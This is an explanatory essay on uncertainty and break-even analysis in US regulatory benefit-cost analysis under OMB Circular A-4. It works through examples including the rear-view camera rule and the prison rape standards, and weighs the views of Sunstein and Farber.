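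When OMB proposed the $1 billion threshold, a watchdog group objected that it was new and "seemingly arbitrary" and that OIRA had not explained it (Center for Effective Government's *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making*). The exact figure is arbitrary, but having some threshold is sensible because a $2 million study is a small expense relative to a billion-dollar rule and a large one relative to a rule that barely qualifies for an RIA. A better complaint might be that OMB left the figure unchanged for twenty years, so inflation alone brought more rules under the requirement.

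Analysts often use a Monte Carlo simulation to build a distribution of net benefits. A computer draws a value for each uncertain input according to how likely each value is, calculates net benefits, and repeats this thousands of times. Where data are missing, experts can estimate the probabilities. OMB mentioned Delphi methods, in which experts typically give estimates over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds, and surveys that keep the experts from influencing one another.

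Suppose the shut-off has a 25 percent chance of saving 20 lives, a 50 percent chance of saving 60 and a 25 percent chance of saving 120. It still costs $300 million, and a statistical life is still worth $10 million.

| Lives saved | Probability | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | −$100 million |
| 60 | 50% | +$300 million |
| 120 | 25% | +$900 million |
| 65 (average) | | +$350 million |

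The average is higher than the most likely result because the good surprise is bigger than the bad one. The table also shows a one-in-four chance that the rule will do more harm than good, which readers could not see from the single figure of $300 million in the original analysis.

Some critics would reject the rule for that reason. Commenting on the draft of the 2023 text, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2023) asked OMB to require at least 95 percent certainty that a regulation would be beneficial. The shut-off would fail this test with only 75 percent certainty, and the country would give up an average gain of $350 million a year. Protection against rare disasters would have even more trouble passing. A flood wall may never be needed, so if "beneficial" means that its benefits turn out to exceed its costs, almost no flood wall could pass. The test also puts the whole burden of proof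 on regulating, although a decision to leave the heaters alone rests on the same poor knowledge. The institute's other request, that agencies always report known statistical variation, is much easier to accept and close to what OMB already wanted.

### Worst cases and scenarios

In both versions of the Circular, OMB rejected the practice of assuming the worst case to avoid underestimating a danger. For the shut-off, that would mean assuming 120 lives saved, which gives a monetized benefit of $1.2 billion, nearly twice the expected $650 million. A worst-case figure does not show the range of outcomes or their odds, and it cannot be compared with the expected cost of the rule.

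The error grows when analysts combine cautious assumptions. If there is a one-in-twenty chance that people breathe in as much gas as the analyst assumes, and an independent one-in-twenty chance that the gas is as toxic as assumed, there is only a one-in-400 chance that both are so high. Health scientists often have good reason to make such assumptions, because their task is to find a dose that is safe for nearly everyone, but the economist who uses their figure needs an average. OMB warned in a 2023 footnote that such estimates would probably overstate benefits if presented without a central estimate. In her comment on the draft, republished as Dudley (2025), Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush, asked OMB to give agencies more guidance on the mismatch between risk assessments and benefit-cost analysis.

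An agency must still count the worst case, but weighted by its probability. For the unlikely chemical explosion, that meant counting $120 million a year rather than the full $60 billion.

Both texts let an agency present separate scenarios without numerical probabilities when scientific uncertainty is too great to assign them. In 2003 OMB gave the example of an environmental effect on which there are only a few studies, with strongly divergent results. The agency should then cover a range of plausible scenarios, so a single frightening or reassuring one would not be enough. It should also add any information that might help readers judge which scenario is most likely.

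Scenarios without probabilities do not produce an expected net benefit. If one option is the best in every scenario, the agency doesn't need one. Otherwise it can work out how likely a scenario must be before the choice changes, which is a form of break-even analysis. Take the yearly heater inspection, which costs $150 million more than it returns, compared with the shut-off alone, unless it also protects memory. Suppose one study finds no memory damage and another implies that preventing the damage is worth $900 million a year. Inspection is then $150 million worse than the shut-off in one scenario and $750 million better in the other. If q is the probability that the second study is right,

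750q − 150(1 − q) = 0

and q is one in six. An official who would never put a precise probability on the second study may still be confident that it is above or below one in six.

### Acting now or waiting for better evidence

In 2003 OMB told agencies to consider doing more research before making a rule if uncertainty significantly affected the conclusion about net benefits. It warned that the costs of being wrong could exceed the benefits of a faster decision, especially where a rule requires large or irreversible investments. An agency that went ahead without more research was supposed to explain why further information was not worth its cost, including any harm to the public during the delay.

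The reasoning comes from "real options" analysis, which economists developed for business investments. A firm that can postpone building a factory holds something of value, because it may learn next year that the factory is a bad idea. Suppose a rule requires a one-off investment of $1 billion that nobody can recover. If a suspected danger is real, the rule will bring benefits of $2.4 billion. If it isn't, the rule will bring nothing. The odds are even, so acting now has expected net benefits of

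0.5 × $2,400 million − $1,000 million = $200 million.

Now suppose that a study costing $20 million would settle the question within a year, and that a year's delay would lose $200 million of the benefits if the danger is real. The agency would issue the rule only after a positive result. Leaving discounting aside, waiting is worth

0.5 × ($2,400 million − $200 million − $1,000 million) − $20 million = $580 million.

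Waiting is better by $380 million, even though the rule passes a benefit-cost test today, because it avoids wasting $1 billion in the half of cases where the danger does not exist.

But the answer depends on how much of the benefits a year's delay would lose. If the danger is real and the delay would permanently lose $1.5 billion of the benefits, a rule issued after the study would bring only $900 million in benefits for its $1 billion cost. The agency would then have no reason to issue the rule, and would have spent $20 million on a study that came too late. In this example, acting now is better whenever a year's delay would lose more than $960 million.

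OMB emphasized this second possibility more in 2023. It still recommended real options analysis, but its examples were exhaustible resources and endangered species, where inaction can destroy something permanently. It said that delaying a rule's effects could be especially costly when the rule guards against irreversible harm, and that preserving a natural resource keeps open future uses that nobody has thought of yet. It also suggested that agencies collect missing data as part of a regulation, so that they can learn while regulating. Dudley asked for more guidance on that point as well.

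The mathematics is the same in both versions, and OMB acknowledged in 2003 that delay could harm health, safety and the environment. But an analyst using the 2003 text is likely to look first at the money businesses cannot recover, rather than at irreversible damage, which would likely have come first under the 2023 text. Under either version, an agency has to estimate both when both are large.

### Leaving an uncertain effect out

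In 2023 OMB stated that an agency should not exclude an effect simply because the estimate is highly uncertain. An agency might have another reason to exclude it, such as the effect being negligible. But leaving an effect out of the total usually amounts to entering zero, and OMB noted that even a rough estimate is often more accurate than that. For example, if the shut-off saves between 20 and 120 lives, the analyst knows that zero is too low.

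The 2003 text is less direct, but it does instruct agencies to analyse and present the important uncertainties. Courts have sometimes demanded an estimate on other grounds. The Regulatory Review describes *U.S. Chamber of Commerce v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a case about new governance requirements for mutual funds. The SEC said it had difficulty determining the costs because it could not reliably predict how funds would choose to comply. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to regulations, replied that uncertainty may limit the precision of an estimate but does not excuse the agency from its statutory duty to do its best. The agency had to choose the most plausible of the competing estimates and "to hazard a guess as to which is correct." That duty came from the SEC's own statute rather than Circular A-4, so the ruling does not automatically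 bind agencies that work under other laws. EPA, for example, cited uncertainty in 2026 when it stopped monetizing some air pollution benefits.

In a caution attached to its 2023 rule, OMB told analysts to be "particularly careful when interpreting effects that are highly speculative." It did not define "highly speculative" or explain what being careful involves. The caution covers how analysts interpret effects already in the analysis, so it is weaker than the 2003 passage that lets agencies skip formal analysis of highly speculative side effects.

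The reason for including uncertain effects is also weaker when there is less evidence for them. A rough estimate is better than zero when the analyst has some grounds for it. For the rumoured new heater, an estimate of $500 million in lost savings may be further from the truth than zero. OMB required agencies to show and justify their inferences and assumptions, so whether to include an estimate depends in practice on whether the agency can explain where it came from.

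### Risk aversion and very large losses

So far, every calculation has used expected values, which treat a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000 as equal to a sure loss of $1,000. Most people don't see the two as equal, and many will pay an insurer well over $1,000 to avoid such a risk. But in 2003 OMB told agencies to generally assume that society is risk-neutral, and to justify any other assumption.

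Mondaq's *Why Is Risk Aversion Unaccounted for in Environmental Policy Evaluations* accepts that agencies can ignore risk aversion when only the cost or benefit of the rule itself is uncertain, because the risk is spread over a large population and each person's share is too small to worry about. But some rules reduce a danger that already exists, such as catastrophic climate change, which would hit nearly everyone at once, so people cannot protect themselves by sharing the loss. The article argues that agencies therefore understate the value of reducing such dangers when they ignore risk aversion. It concedes that the size of the adjustment is controversial, but no more so than the choice of a discount rate.

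The 2023 text came much closer to this view. OMB told agencies to account for risk aversion where practicable, but said they could reasonably ignore it when a rule has only modest effects on each person, when people are fully insured, or when the evidence suggests that those concerned are not risk averse, as is often the case with firms. OMB also noted that a benefit is worth more if it arrives when people are otherwise badly off. An irrigation rule that saves a farmer $5,000 in a drought is worth more than one that adds $5,000 to a bumper harvest, even if droughts and bumper harvests are equally common.

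An analyst quantifies risk aversion by finding the certainty equivalent, which is the sure sum a person would accept in place of an uncertain gain or loss. Analysts can sometimes estimate it from insurance premiums. Suppose a workshop has a one in a thousand chance each year of a fire that would cost $500,000. The expected loss is $500 a year. If the owner chooses to pay a premium of $650 a year, avoiding the risk is worth at least that much to the owner, and an analysis that used $500 would undervalue a fire safety rule.

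OMB warned that people often misjudge small chances of large losses, and that it is hard to learn what they would pay to avoid unprecedented risks or risks to future generations. For such cases it offered a formula, which assumes that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they have. Suppose a policy has probability p of multiplying a person's income by α for one year. The multiplier that converts the expected effect into its certainty equivalent is

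M = { [p × α^(1−ε) + (1 − p)]^(1/(1−ε)) − 1 } ÷ (pα − p).

ε measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. When ε is 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone and M is always 1. OMB's default ε for weighting the incomes of rich and poor was 1.4. OMB used the same parameter in this formula but noted that other values might suit other rules.

For a 1 percent chance of losing 90 percent of income, p is 0.01 and α is 0.1. With ε at 1.4, the exponent 1 − ε is −0.4, and 0.1 to the power −0.4 is about 2.512. The bracket is then

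0.01 × 2.512 + 0.99 = 1.01512.

Raising this to the power −2.5, which is 1 ÷ −0.4, gives 0.9632. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.0368. The expected change in income, pα − p, is −0.009, so M is about 4.1. Someone who earns $60,000 has an expected loss of $540 but would give up about $2,200 to avoid the risk.

For a 1 percent chance of doubling income, α is 2, and 2 to the power −0.4 is about 0.758. The bracket is 0.99758, and raising it to the power −2.5 gives 1.00608. The certainty equivalent is therefore a gain of 0.608 percent of income, against an expected gain of 1 percent, and M is about 0.61. The same person would trade this chance, which has an expected gain of $600, for about $365 in cash.

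Under these assumptions, a dollar of expected loss from the first gamble counts nearly seven times as much as a dollar of expected gain from the second. A rule that protects people from ruin but takes away a chance of becoming rich could therefore look poor on expected values but good on certainty equivalents.

The multiplier of 4.1 for the 90 percent loss is sensitive to ε. It falls to 2.5 if ε is 1, which requires a logarithmic version of the formula, and rises to 9.2 if ε is 2. Scott Farrow of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, a peer reviewer whose comments Blomquist collected, said that the draft did not support the figure of 1.4 and that the case for it depended on a very long footnote. He was objecting to its use in weighting incomes, but his doubt matters at least as much when the figure is applied to risk, because people's attitudes to their own risks may differ from their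 attitudes to inequality.

The formula behaves worse as the loss approaches everything a person has. The multipliers below hold p at 1 percent and ε at 1.4.

| Share of income lost | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 4.1 |
| 99% | 12.3 |
| 99.9% | 29.3 |
| 99.99% | 56 |
| 100% (limit) | 100 |

The multiplier can't exceed 100 because a person can't give up more than their whole income. The ceiling at probability p is 1 ÷ p, so it grows without limit as the probability shrinks. For a one-in-a-million risk, the ceiling is a million.

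Suppose someone with an income of $60,000 faces a one-in-a-million chance of losing nearly all of it. The expected loss is about six cents. Under the formula, the person would pay about $12 to avoid the risk if the disaster would leave them with one dollar, about $77 if it would leave one cent, and the full $60,000 if it would leave nothing. No agency could defend a result that depends so heavily on whether the person is left with one cent or nothing.

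When ε is 1 or more, the formula gives a certainty-equivalent income of zero for any chance of human extinction, whether 1 percent or one in a trillion, because extinction would leave no income. A safeguard that eliminated the risk would therefore be worth all the income people have, while one that cut it from 1 percent to half a percent would appear to be worth nothing, because the certainty equivalent would still be zero. These results follow from the assumed shape of people's preferences, not from any evidence about extinction. With ε at 0.5, a 1 percent chance of total loss would have a multiplier of only about 2. The formula also covers only income, so it leaves out the value of the lives themselves.

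OMB described the formula as "one simple approach" and mentioned alternatives, so it probably never meant agencies to use it at this extreme. The formula is no longer official guidance, because it lapsed with the rest of the 2023 text. An agency can still adjust for risk aversion under the 2003 text, but it has to justify departing from the default and choose its own method.

### How accurate the estimates have been

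Researchers can check some of these forecasts years later. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predicted and actual costs for 28 environmental and safety rules and found that regulators had overestimated total costs for 14 and underestimated them for 3.

For rules from EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, estimates of the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, were often about right, and errors went in both directions. Regulators more often misjudged how much would change, because they got the baseline wrong or expected too much compliance. In the heater example, if only 15 million people use the heaters instead of 20 million, the shut-off costs $225 million instead of $300 million, but it also saves 45 lives instead of 60. Harrington and his colleagues cautioned that the estimated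 benefits of these rules may also have been too high, although critics of industry often cite overestimated costs as proof that regulation is a better bargain than it looks. For rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, unit costs were consistently lower than predicted, partly because firms found cheaper methods that nobody had foreseen.

*Validating Regulatory Analysis*, OMB's 2005 report to Congress, examined benefits as well as costs for 47 rules. Agencies had overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs for 22 rules, underestimated it for 14 and got it about right for 11. OMB concluded that agencies were more likely to overestimate benefits than costs. Harrington disagreed in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006). Using a larger set of 61 rules, he found that agencies tended to overestimate both, with no clear bias in the ratio.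 This would be expected if most errors were in the number of heaters, factories or cars a rule affects, because those errors change benefits and costs together.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Retrospective Cost Analyses of EPA Regulations* (2014), by Kopits, McGartland and colleagues, examined a handful of EPA rules and found some signs of overestimated costs but too little data for a firm conclusion. The larger studies have a different weakness, because they cover rules that someone had a reason and enough data to revisit rather than a random sample.

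Rules against rare disasters are the least likely to be among them. The chemical storage rule, for example, cuts the annual chance of an explosion from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. The chance of no explosion in twenty years is 67 percent without the rule and 74 percent with it, so an evaluator who saw no explosions in that time would learn almost nothing about whether the rule had worked.

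## Break-even analysis in the rear-view camera and prison rape rules

In 2012 the Justice Department issued standards against sexual abuse in prisons, and in 2014 the Transportation Department required rear-view cameras in new cars. Both departments worked under the 2003 Circular and relied on benefits they could not fully express in dollars. The Transportation Department could estimate how many deaths its rule would prevent, but the monetized benefits fell well short of the costs. The Justice Department could put a dollar value on sparing someone from abuse but had no estimate of how many people its standards would spare. Break-even analysis, which calculates how large the missing benefit must be for total benefits to equal costs, is much more helpful for the prison standards than for the cameras.

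### The camera rule

Reversing cars and light trucks were killing about 210 people a year in the United States and injuring about 15,000. In 2007 Congress told the Transportation Department to improve drivers' view of the area behind them. The department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility*, in April 2014. It requires new vehicles under 10,000 pounds to show the driver a zone 10 feet by 20 feet directly behind the vehicle, and carmakers had until May 2018 to comply fully.

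The agency estimated that cameras would prevent 28 to 33 percent of these crashes, or 58 to 69 deaths a year, once every vehicle on the road had one in about 2054. But it expected 73 percent of new vehicles to have cameras by 2018 even without the rule. It therefore counted only the remaining vehicles, which reduced the rule's estimated benefit to 13 to 15 deaths and 1,125 to 1,332 injuries prevented a year.

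A camera would cost $43 to $45 in a vehicle that already had a screen and $132 to $142 in one that did not. The agency's totals, in millions of 2010 dollars a year, were as follows.

| Estimate | Cost | Benefits at 7% | Net at 7% | Benefits at 3% | Net at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary (cheapest camera, existing screens) | 546 | 265 | −281 | 344 | −202 |
| Low (wider camera, new screens) | 620 | 305 | −315 | 396 | −224 |
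| High (wider camera, existing screens) | 557 | 305 | −252 | 396 | −161 |

The percentages are discount rates, the annual rates at which an analyst reduces the value of future benefits. Buyers pay for the camera at once and get the benefits over the life of the car, so a higher rate makes the rule look worse. The rule falls short of breaking even in every row at both rates, by $161 million to $315 million a year.

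NHTSA also calculated a net cost of $15.9 million to $26.3 million per "equivalent life saved," a unit that counts injuries as fractions of a death. For the rule to break even, a life would have to be worth that much, which is 1.8 to 2.9 times the value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $9 million that the Transportation Department was using.

That calculation raises the value of injuries along with the value of deaths. If injuries keep their usual value and deaths alone have to make up the primary shortfall, each of the 13 to 15 deaths must be worth another $13 million to $22 million on top of the $9 million. (This is approximate, because the dollar figures include discounting and the number of deaths does not.)

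The break-even value of a life hardly depends on the baseline, which is the share of vehicles that would have had cameras without the law. NHTSA could not tell how many carmakers were adding cameras because customers wanted them and how many because Congress had already ordered a rule. If it attributed half of the latest increase in cameras to the law, the baseline would be only 59 percent. Costs would then be $827 million to $924 million and benefits $398 million to $595 million. The shortfall would grow by about half, but costs and benefits would grow in nearly the same proportion.

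### The reasons without numbers

NHTSA gave several reasons to think the monetized benefits were too low. Many victims are very young or old and cannot protect themselves. Children under five account for 31 percent of the deaths and people 70 and over for 26 percent. Most people also place a high value on children's lives. The driver is often a parent or another relative, whose grief has no dollar value in the analysis.

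Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, adds in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) that cameras make driving and parking easier, a benefit the department could not quantify. He writes that the department relied heavily on unquantified benefits but did no formal break-even analysis. The 2003 Circular called for one in this case because the economic case depended on those benefits.

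Some of these reasons are better than others. NHTSA mentioned people with disabilities among the vulnerable victims, but its own crash data for 2007 to 2010 showed few such cases: one death of a person with impaired vision and two injuries to people in wheelchairs, plus a dozen cases in which the victim was recorded only as "impaired." Toddlers' inability to understand danger is a good reason to prefer cameras to warning sounds or publicity campaigns, but it is less clear why it should make preventing a death more valuable.

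The parents' grief is a real loss that the VSL leaves out, but Sunstein notes that agencies normally leave out the losses of friends and family for every kind of death. An agency that counts avoided grief as a benefit of cameras should also count it as a benefit of cleaner air. Backover crashes would then differ only in the parent's additional burden of having caused the death.

Sunstein tried to show that the unquantified benefits could plausibly fill the gap. He supposed that easier driving was worth at least $30 per car. In the April 2014 draft of his article, he multiplied this by 60,000 cars and got $180 million, but the correct product is $1.8 million. A total of $180 million would require six million cars. On NHTSA's figures, the rule would add cameras to 27 percent of 16 million new vehicles a year, or about 4.3 million, which makes the benefit about $130 million.

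He also cited research suggesting that parents value a young child's life at $18 million, double the usual figure. With about five children's lives saved a year, this adds $45 million, and a value of $27 million per child would add $90 million. With the number of cars corrected, his additions change the primary estimate as follows.

| Unquantified benefits included | Amount added | Net at 3% | Net at 7% |
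|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience at $30 per car | $130 million | −$72 million | −$151 million |
| Convenience, and $18 million per child | $175 million | −$27 million | −$106 million |
| Convenience, and $27 million per child | $220 million | +$18 million | −$61 million |

Sunstein concluded that the benefits and costs were essentially equal and that the decision was entirely reasonable. The corrected figures support a weaker conclusion, because the rule breaks even only with the highest value for a child's life and the lower discount rate, or with a higher value for convenience. Without any adjustment for children, convenience would have to be worth $47 to $65 per car.

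The $30 is also a guess. The buyers who most wanted a camera were already getting one, so the rule mainly affected people who had not chosen to pay for one, even though it cost only about $45 in many cars. Sunstein acknowledged this problem in a footnote. He suggested that buyers might not know how useful a camera is until they have used one. That is plausible, and an agency could test it by asking owners how much they would accept to have their cameras removed. Without such evidence, $30 is not a lower bound.

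Congress had left the agency little choice. NHTSA tested cheaper devices, but they did not do what the law required. Drivers with sensors mostly ignored the warning or paused briefly before reversing again, and extra mirrors gave a view that was too small and distorted. Under Executive Order 12866, the statute took priority over the net-benefit test. The unquantified benefits helped explain the rule to the public, but the rule would have been lawful without them.

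### The prison standards

Congress passed the Prison Rape Elimination Act in 2003. The Department of Justice's *National Standards to Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Prison Rape* (2012) took effect on August 20, 2012. The standards apply to prisons, jails, juvenile facilities, police lockups and community confinement facilities, and cover topics such as supervision, staff training, inmate screening and the investigation of complaints.

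The Department of Justice's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) estimates that full compliance by every facility in the country would cost $6.9 billion over fifteen years, or $468.5 million a year. Supervision and video monitoring account for about $120 million of the annual figure. The Department expected actual spending to be lower because the act gives states an incentive to comply but does not compel them.

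To value the benefits, the Department of Justice divided abuse into six categories for adults and five for juveniles, by factors such as force, injury and repetition. It then valued each category in two ways. The first was willingness to pay, based on studies of what the public would pay to reduce crimes such as rape. The second was victim compensation, the sum an average victim might accept for the harm. This sum covered medical and mental health care, plus an amount for pain and suffering that the Department drew mainly from jury verdicts.

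For an adult in the most serious category, the first method gave about $310,000 per victim and the second about $480,000. The figure for a juvenile was $675,000. The Department of Justice preferred the compensation method. The department counted victims rather than incidents and adjusted the values because many victims are abused more than once.

Sunstein agreed with that preference. The willingness-to-pay figure came from a survey that asked residents of one region what they would pay to prevent rapes in general, rather than to reduce their own risk. Asking prisoners what they would pay would not work well either, because most have very little money, so their answers would understate the harm.

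The Department used government surveys to estimate a baseline. Under its preferred method, more than 209,400 people were victims of sexual abuse in prisons, jails and juvenile facilities in 2008. At least 78,500 adults and 4,300 juveniles suffered abuse in the most serious categories. Eliminating all of this abuse would be worth about $51.9 billion a year, an average of roughly $248,000 per victim.

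The Department of Justice calculated how many fewer victims there would have to be each year for its standards to break even. It did not estimate how much of the abuse the standards would prevent.

| Type of facility | Victims in 2008 | Annual cost | Reduction needed | Share of victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisons | 89,688 | $64.9 million | 282 | 0.3% |
| Jails | 109,181 | $163.4 million | 686 | 0.6% |
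| Juvenile facilities | 10,553 | $131.9 million | 266 | 2.5% |
| Lockups | Unknown | $95.5 million | 385 | Unknown |
| Community confinement | Unknown | $12.8 million | 52 | Unknown |
| All | | $468.5 million | 1,671 | |

For the three types of facility with a baseline, taken together, the required reduction is 0.69 percent under the Department's preferred methods. It rises to 1.34 percent with the lowest count of victims and the lower valuation. Dividing 1,671 by 209,400 gives 0.8 percent, which is not quite the right share because the 1,671 includes 437 people in lockups and community facilities, which the baseline does not cover.

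(A reduction of 0.69 percent is about 1,450 people, more than the 1,234 in the first three rows. The rows assume that juvenile facilities prevent enough abuse to cover their own high costs, and the Department put a higher value on each juvenile. If abuse fell by the same percentage everywhere, more of the people spared would be adults, so the total number would have to be larger.)

These results do not depend much on the disputed dollar values. Even if the Department overstated the value of sparing each victim by a factor of ten, prisons, jails and juvenile facilities would need to reduce abuse by only about 7 percent to break even. Many people who disagree about what such a harm is worth could accept that threshold. Juvenile facilities are a harder case because they need a 2.5 percent reduction even at the Department's own values. Nearly half of their cost comes from the supervision requirements,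 which include minimum staff-to-resident ratios.

Like NHTSA, the Department of Justice described benefits it could not monetize. It mentioned benefits to victims' families, prison staff, and inmates who are not victims, and it cited the constitutional right to protection from cruel and unusual punishment. The camera rule needed such benefits to break even, while for the prison standards they only lower a break-even threshold that was already low.

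### Bounds and comparison cases

Sunstein thinks break-even analysis works best when an agency can put an upper or lower bound on the missing benefit. He gives the example of a company deciding whether to invest in some apartments. It doesn't know what they will rent for, but it knows that it needs $800 a month and that worse apartments nearby rent for $900. The company can go ahead without a precise estimate.

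If there is no bound, he suggests comparing the benefit with one that agencies have already valued. It would be hard to defend spending more to prevent an injury than agencies spend to prevent a death, so the VSL can serve as a ceiling for many smaller harms. It also helps to know how many people or places will benefit. A $200 million rule that slightly improves twenty small lakes costs $10 million per lake, which is difficult to justify. The same rule would cost $1,000 per body of water if it substantially improved 200,000 of them.

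An agency without bounds or comparisons can still state the conditions under which the benefits would justify the costs, which Sunstein calls a conditional justification. Readers can then see what evidence is missing and check the assumptions later. But he admits that this may not settle the decision, and that an agency that proceeds on this basis may be "relying on a hunch, or stating the conclusion."

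The prison standards come close to meeting his first test. The value of preventing a serious assault has a plausible lower bound, and the number of victims has been measured. But the Department had no lower bound on how well the standards would work. It wrote only that at least the break-even reduction was "reasonable to expect". Sunstein, who was running OIRA when the Department completed the analysis and might be expected to defend it, said the Department should have explained why.

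The camera rule's break-even analysis depends on comparison cases, and the available ones give mixed results. The ordinary VSL is too low for the rule to break even. The $18 million value for a child's life helps, but it applies to only about a third of the deaths. If higher values for young children made up the whole shortfall, each child's life would have to be worth $43 million to $70 million more than the ordinary VSL.

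Agencies can also make a break-even threshold look large or small by choosing the unit in which they express it. In a 2010 rule on access for disabled people, the Justice Department calculated that one requirement for toilets would break even if users valued safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at just under 5 cents a visit. For another requirement, the figure was about $2.20. Sunstein found these per-visit figures misleading. Someone who uses the toilet twice a day for 300 working days makes 600 visits a year, so $2 a visit comes to $1,200 a year.

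The camera rule's primary shortfall of $202 million to $281 million can likewise be expressed as $13 million to $22 million per death, $47 to $65 per added camera, or less than a dollar per American. All three are arithmetically correct. The figure per camera is the most useful for judging convenience, because the car's owner receives that benefit, and the figure per death is the most useful for judging grief. The figure per American is useful only if the whole public values protecting other people's children, and even then it proves little, because almost any federal rule looks cheap when 320 million people share the cost.

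### Farber's objections

Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, replied to Sunstein in *Breaking Bad?* (2014) that the case for break-even analysis remained unproven. He accepted that it could be useful in some cases, but his main worry was that it would make officials overconfident where they know least.

He questioned whether an agency that cannot estimate a risk can reliably put bounds on it. Officials may share the same blind spots, look for evidence that supports what they already believe, or forget about disasters that have not happened recently. Even accurate bounds don't help much when the plausible range includes the break-even point.

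Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million. There is a 90 percent chance that it will prevent $50 million of harm, and a 10 percent chance that it will prevent $2 billion. The benefits will probably fall short of the costs, but the expected benefit is

0.9 × $50 million + 0.1 × $2,000 million = $245 million.

An official who asked only whether the benefits were likely to reach the threshold would reject a good rule. If nobody knows that the second probability is 10 percent, the official cannot decide from the threshold alone. This problem matters most for rare catastrophes but little for the cameras, because backover crashes happen often enough to be counted and NHTSA had tested how well the cameras worked.

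For the prison standards, the objection applies mainly to lockups and community facilities. To break even in lockups, the standards have to spare 385 people a year, but nobody knows how many people are abused there. If only 400 were, the standards would have to eliminate nearly all of the abuse, even though 385 is small compared with the more than 13 million arrests police make each year. Prisons and jails have a baseline for abuse, which rules out mistaking a demanding threshold for an easy one.

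Farber's criticism of comparison cases is more damaging to the camera rule. The VSL comes largely from the extra wages workers demand for slightly riskier jobs. It doesn't measure a parent's grief, or what the public thinks it owes people who cannot protect themselves. Farber likened weighing such values against each other to comparing "the weight of an apple with the color of an orange."

He also showed how easily framing changes intuitions. Few people would say that slightly cleaner water in one lake is worth as much as a human life. But many might pay 25 cents, the price of a cigarette, to keep a gallon of a nasty pollutant out of the lake. If ten factories each discharge 12,000 gallons a day, the total is $30,000 a day, or about $11 million a year, which is more than the VSL.

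Farber also doubted the dollar values in the prison analysis. They imply that a person would accept an additional one-in-a-hundred annual risk of rape for a raise of about $4,000, and he saw no particular reason to believe this. He is probably right, but this does not weaken the case for the standards. If people would demand $40,000 instead, the harm from each rape is ten times as large, and the standards need to prevent only a tenth as many rapes to break even.

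Farber's most serious objection to the prison analysis was that break-even analysis encourages agencies to compare the proposed rule only with having no rule. A rule that easily breaks even may still have much lower net benefits than a stricter one. The prison standards passed the break-even test so easily that several commenters asked for stronger ones. The Department refused, partly because states might not adopt stricter standards in full. Farber called its grounds dubious, since a state that does not comply avoids the costs as well as losing the benefits.

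Suppose stronger standards cost another $250 million a year. To break even at about $250,000 per victim, they would have to spare another 1,000 people a year from abuse, which is half a percent of the baseline. Whether they would do so depends on what the additional money achieves, which can't be inferred from the results of the first $468.5 million alone. The Department of Justice asked the public for data on how the cost of preventing abuse changes as abuse declines, and received none. It assumed that costs and benefits would rise in proportion over the small range it was considering. That assumption was adequate for finding the break-even point, but not for choosing how strict the standards should be.

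The Department had a better legal reason for restraint, because the act forbids standards that impose "substantial additional costs" on prison authorities. It calculated that full compliance would add 0.6 percent to the $79.5 billion the country spent on corrections each year, and concluded that this was not substantial. Standards that cost twice as much would have added only 1.2 percent, so the limit alone does not explain why the Department did not adopt more expensive ones.

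Farber also thought that break-even figures could give "a misleading sense of quantitative objectivity" to decisions that officials really make on political grounds. For example, the Department of Justice used several tables to calculate the figure of 1,671, but its decision to issue the standards depends on one sentence, with no number in it, about what was reasonable to expect.

He would sometimes use the statute to settle close cases. The prison act calls for "zero tolerance" of rape and makes preventing it a priority, so he argued that the Department should resolve doubts in favour of protection. The same approach gives a clearer answer for the cameras than any estimate of grief or convenience, because Congress had specifically ordered the agency to expand the driver's view. It would not help where Congress had said nothing about the risk.

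### Stating an estimate and revising it

Farber listed more formal methods for cases where the odds are unknown. One gives a weight to the worst plausible outcome and the remaining weight to the best. Suppose the worst outcome is that the prison standards have no effect, and the best is that they reduce abuse by 5 percent. For prisons, jails and juvenile facilities, the annual cost is about $360 million and a 5 percent reduction is worth about $2,594 million, so net benefits lie between −$360 million and +$2,234 million. With a weight of w on the worst outcome, the standards break even when

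−360w + 2,234(1 − w) = 0,

which gives w = 0.86. Only a very pessimistic official would reject them. The 5 percent is invented, however, and the answer depends on it. If the best plausible reduction were 1 percent, w would be about 0.31.

Masur and Posner, the Chicago professors, would go further. They want agencies to state explicit estimates, even rough ones, and update them as evidence arrives. In this Bayesian approach, an agency starts with probabilities based on what it knows and revises them according to how well each possibility predicts the new evidence.

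For the prison standards, the Department might have started with a 20 percent chance of no effect, a 50 percent chance of a 1 percent reduction and a 30 percent chance of a 5 percent reduction. These figures are only an illustration. They give an expected reduction of

0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 2%,

worth about $1,038 million a year against a cost of $360 million.

Now suppose a survey several years later finds no clear fall in abuse. Suppose also that the chance of this result was 90 percent if the standards had no effect, 60 percent if they had reduced abuse by 1 percent (surveys easily miss such a small change), and 10 percent if they had reduced it by 5 percent. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of this survey result, then rescaling so the new probabilities add up to 100 percent, gives the following.

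| Reduction in abuse | Starting probability | Chance of this survey result | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 90% | 35% |
| 1% | 50% | 60% | 59% |
| 5% | 30% | 10% | 6% |

The expected reduction falls to about 0.9 percent, worth $458 million. The standards still pass, but by a much smaller margin, and another disappointing survey could reverse the result. With only the break-even figure, officials would know that they needed a reduction of 0.69 percent, but not how much the survey should change their minds.

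Explicit estimates would answer Farber's complaint that the judgement is hidden, since anyone could see the 20, 50 and 30 percent and argue with them, but they would not make the judgement more accurate. An agency that wants to issue a rule can choose optimistic starting figures, and might find them easier to defend than a vague sentence because a number looks like the result of research. Updating the estimates corrects the error only if someone collects the evidence. This is feasible for prisons because the government already surveys inmates, although standards that encourage victims to come forward could make abuse appear to increase.

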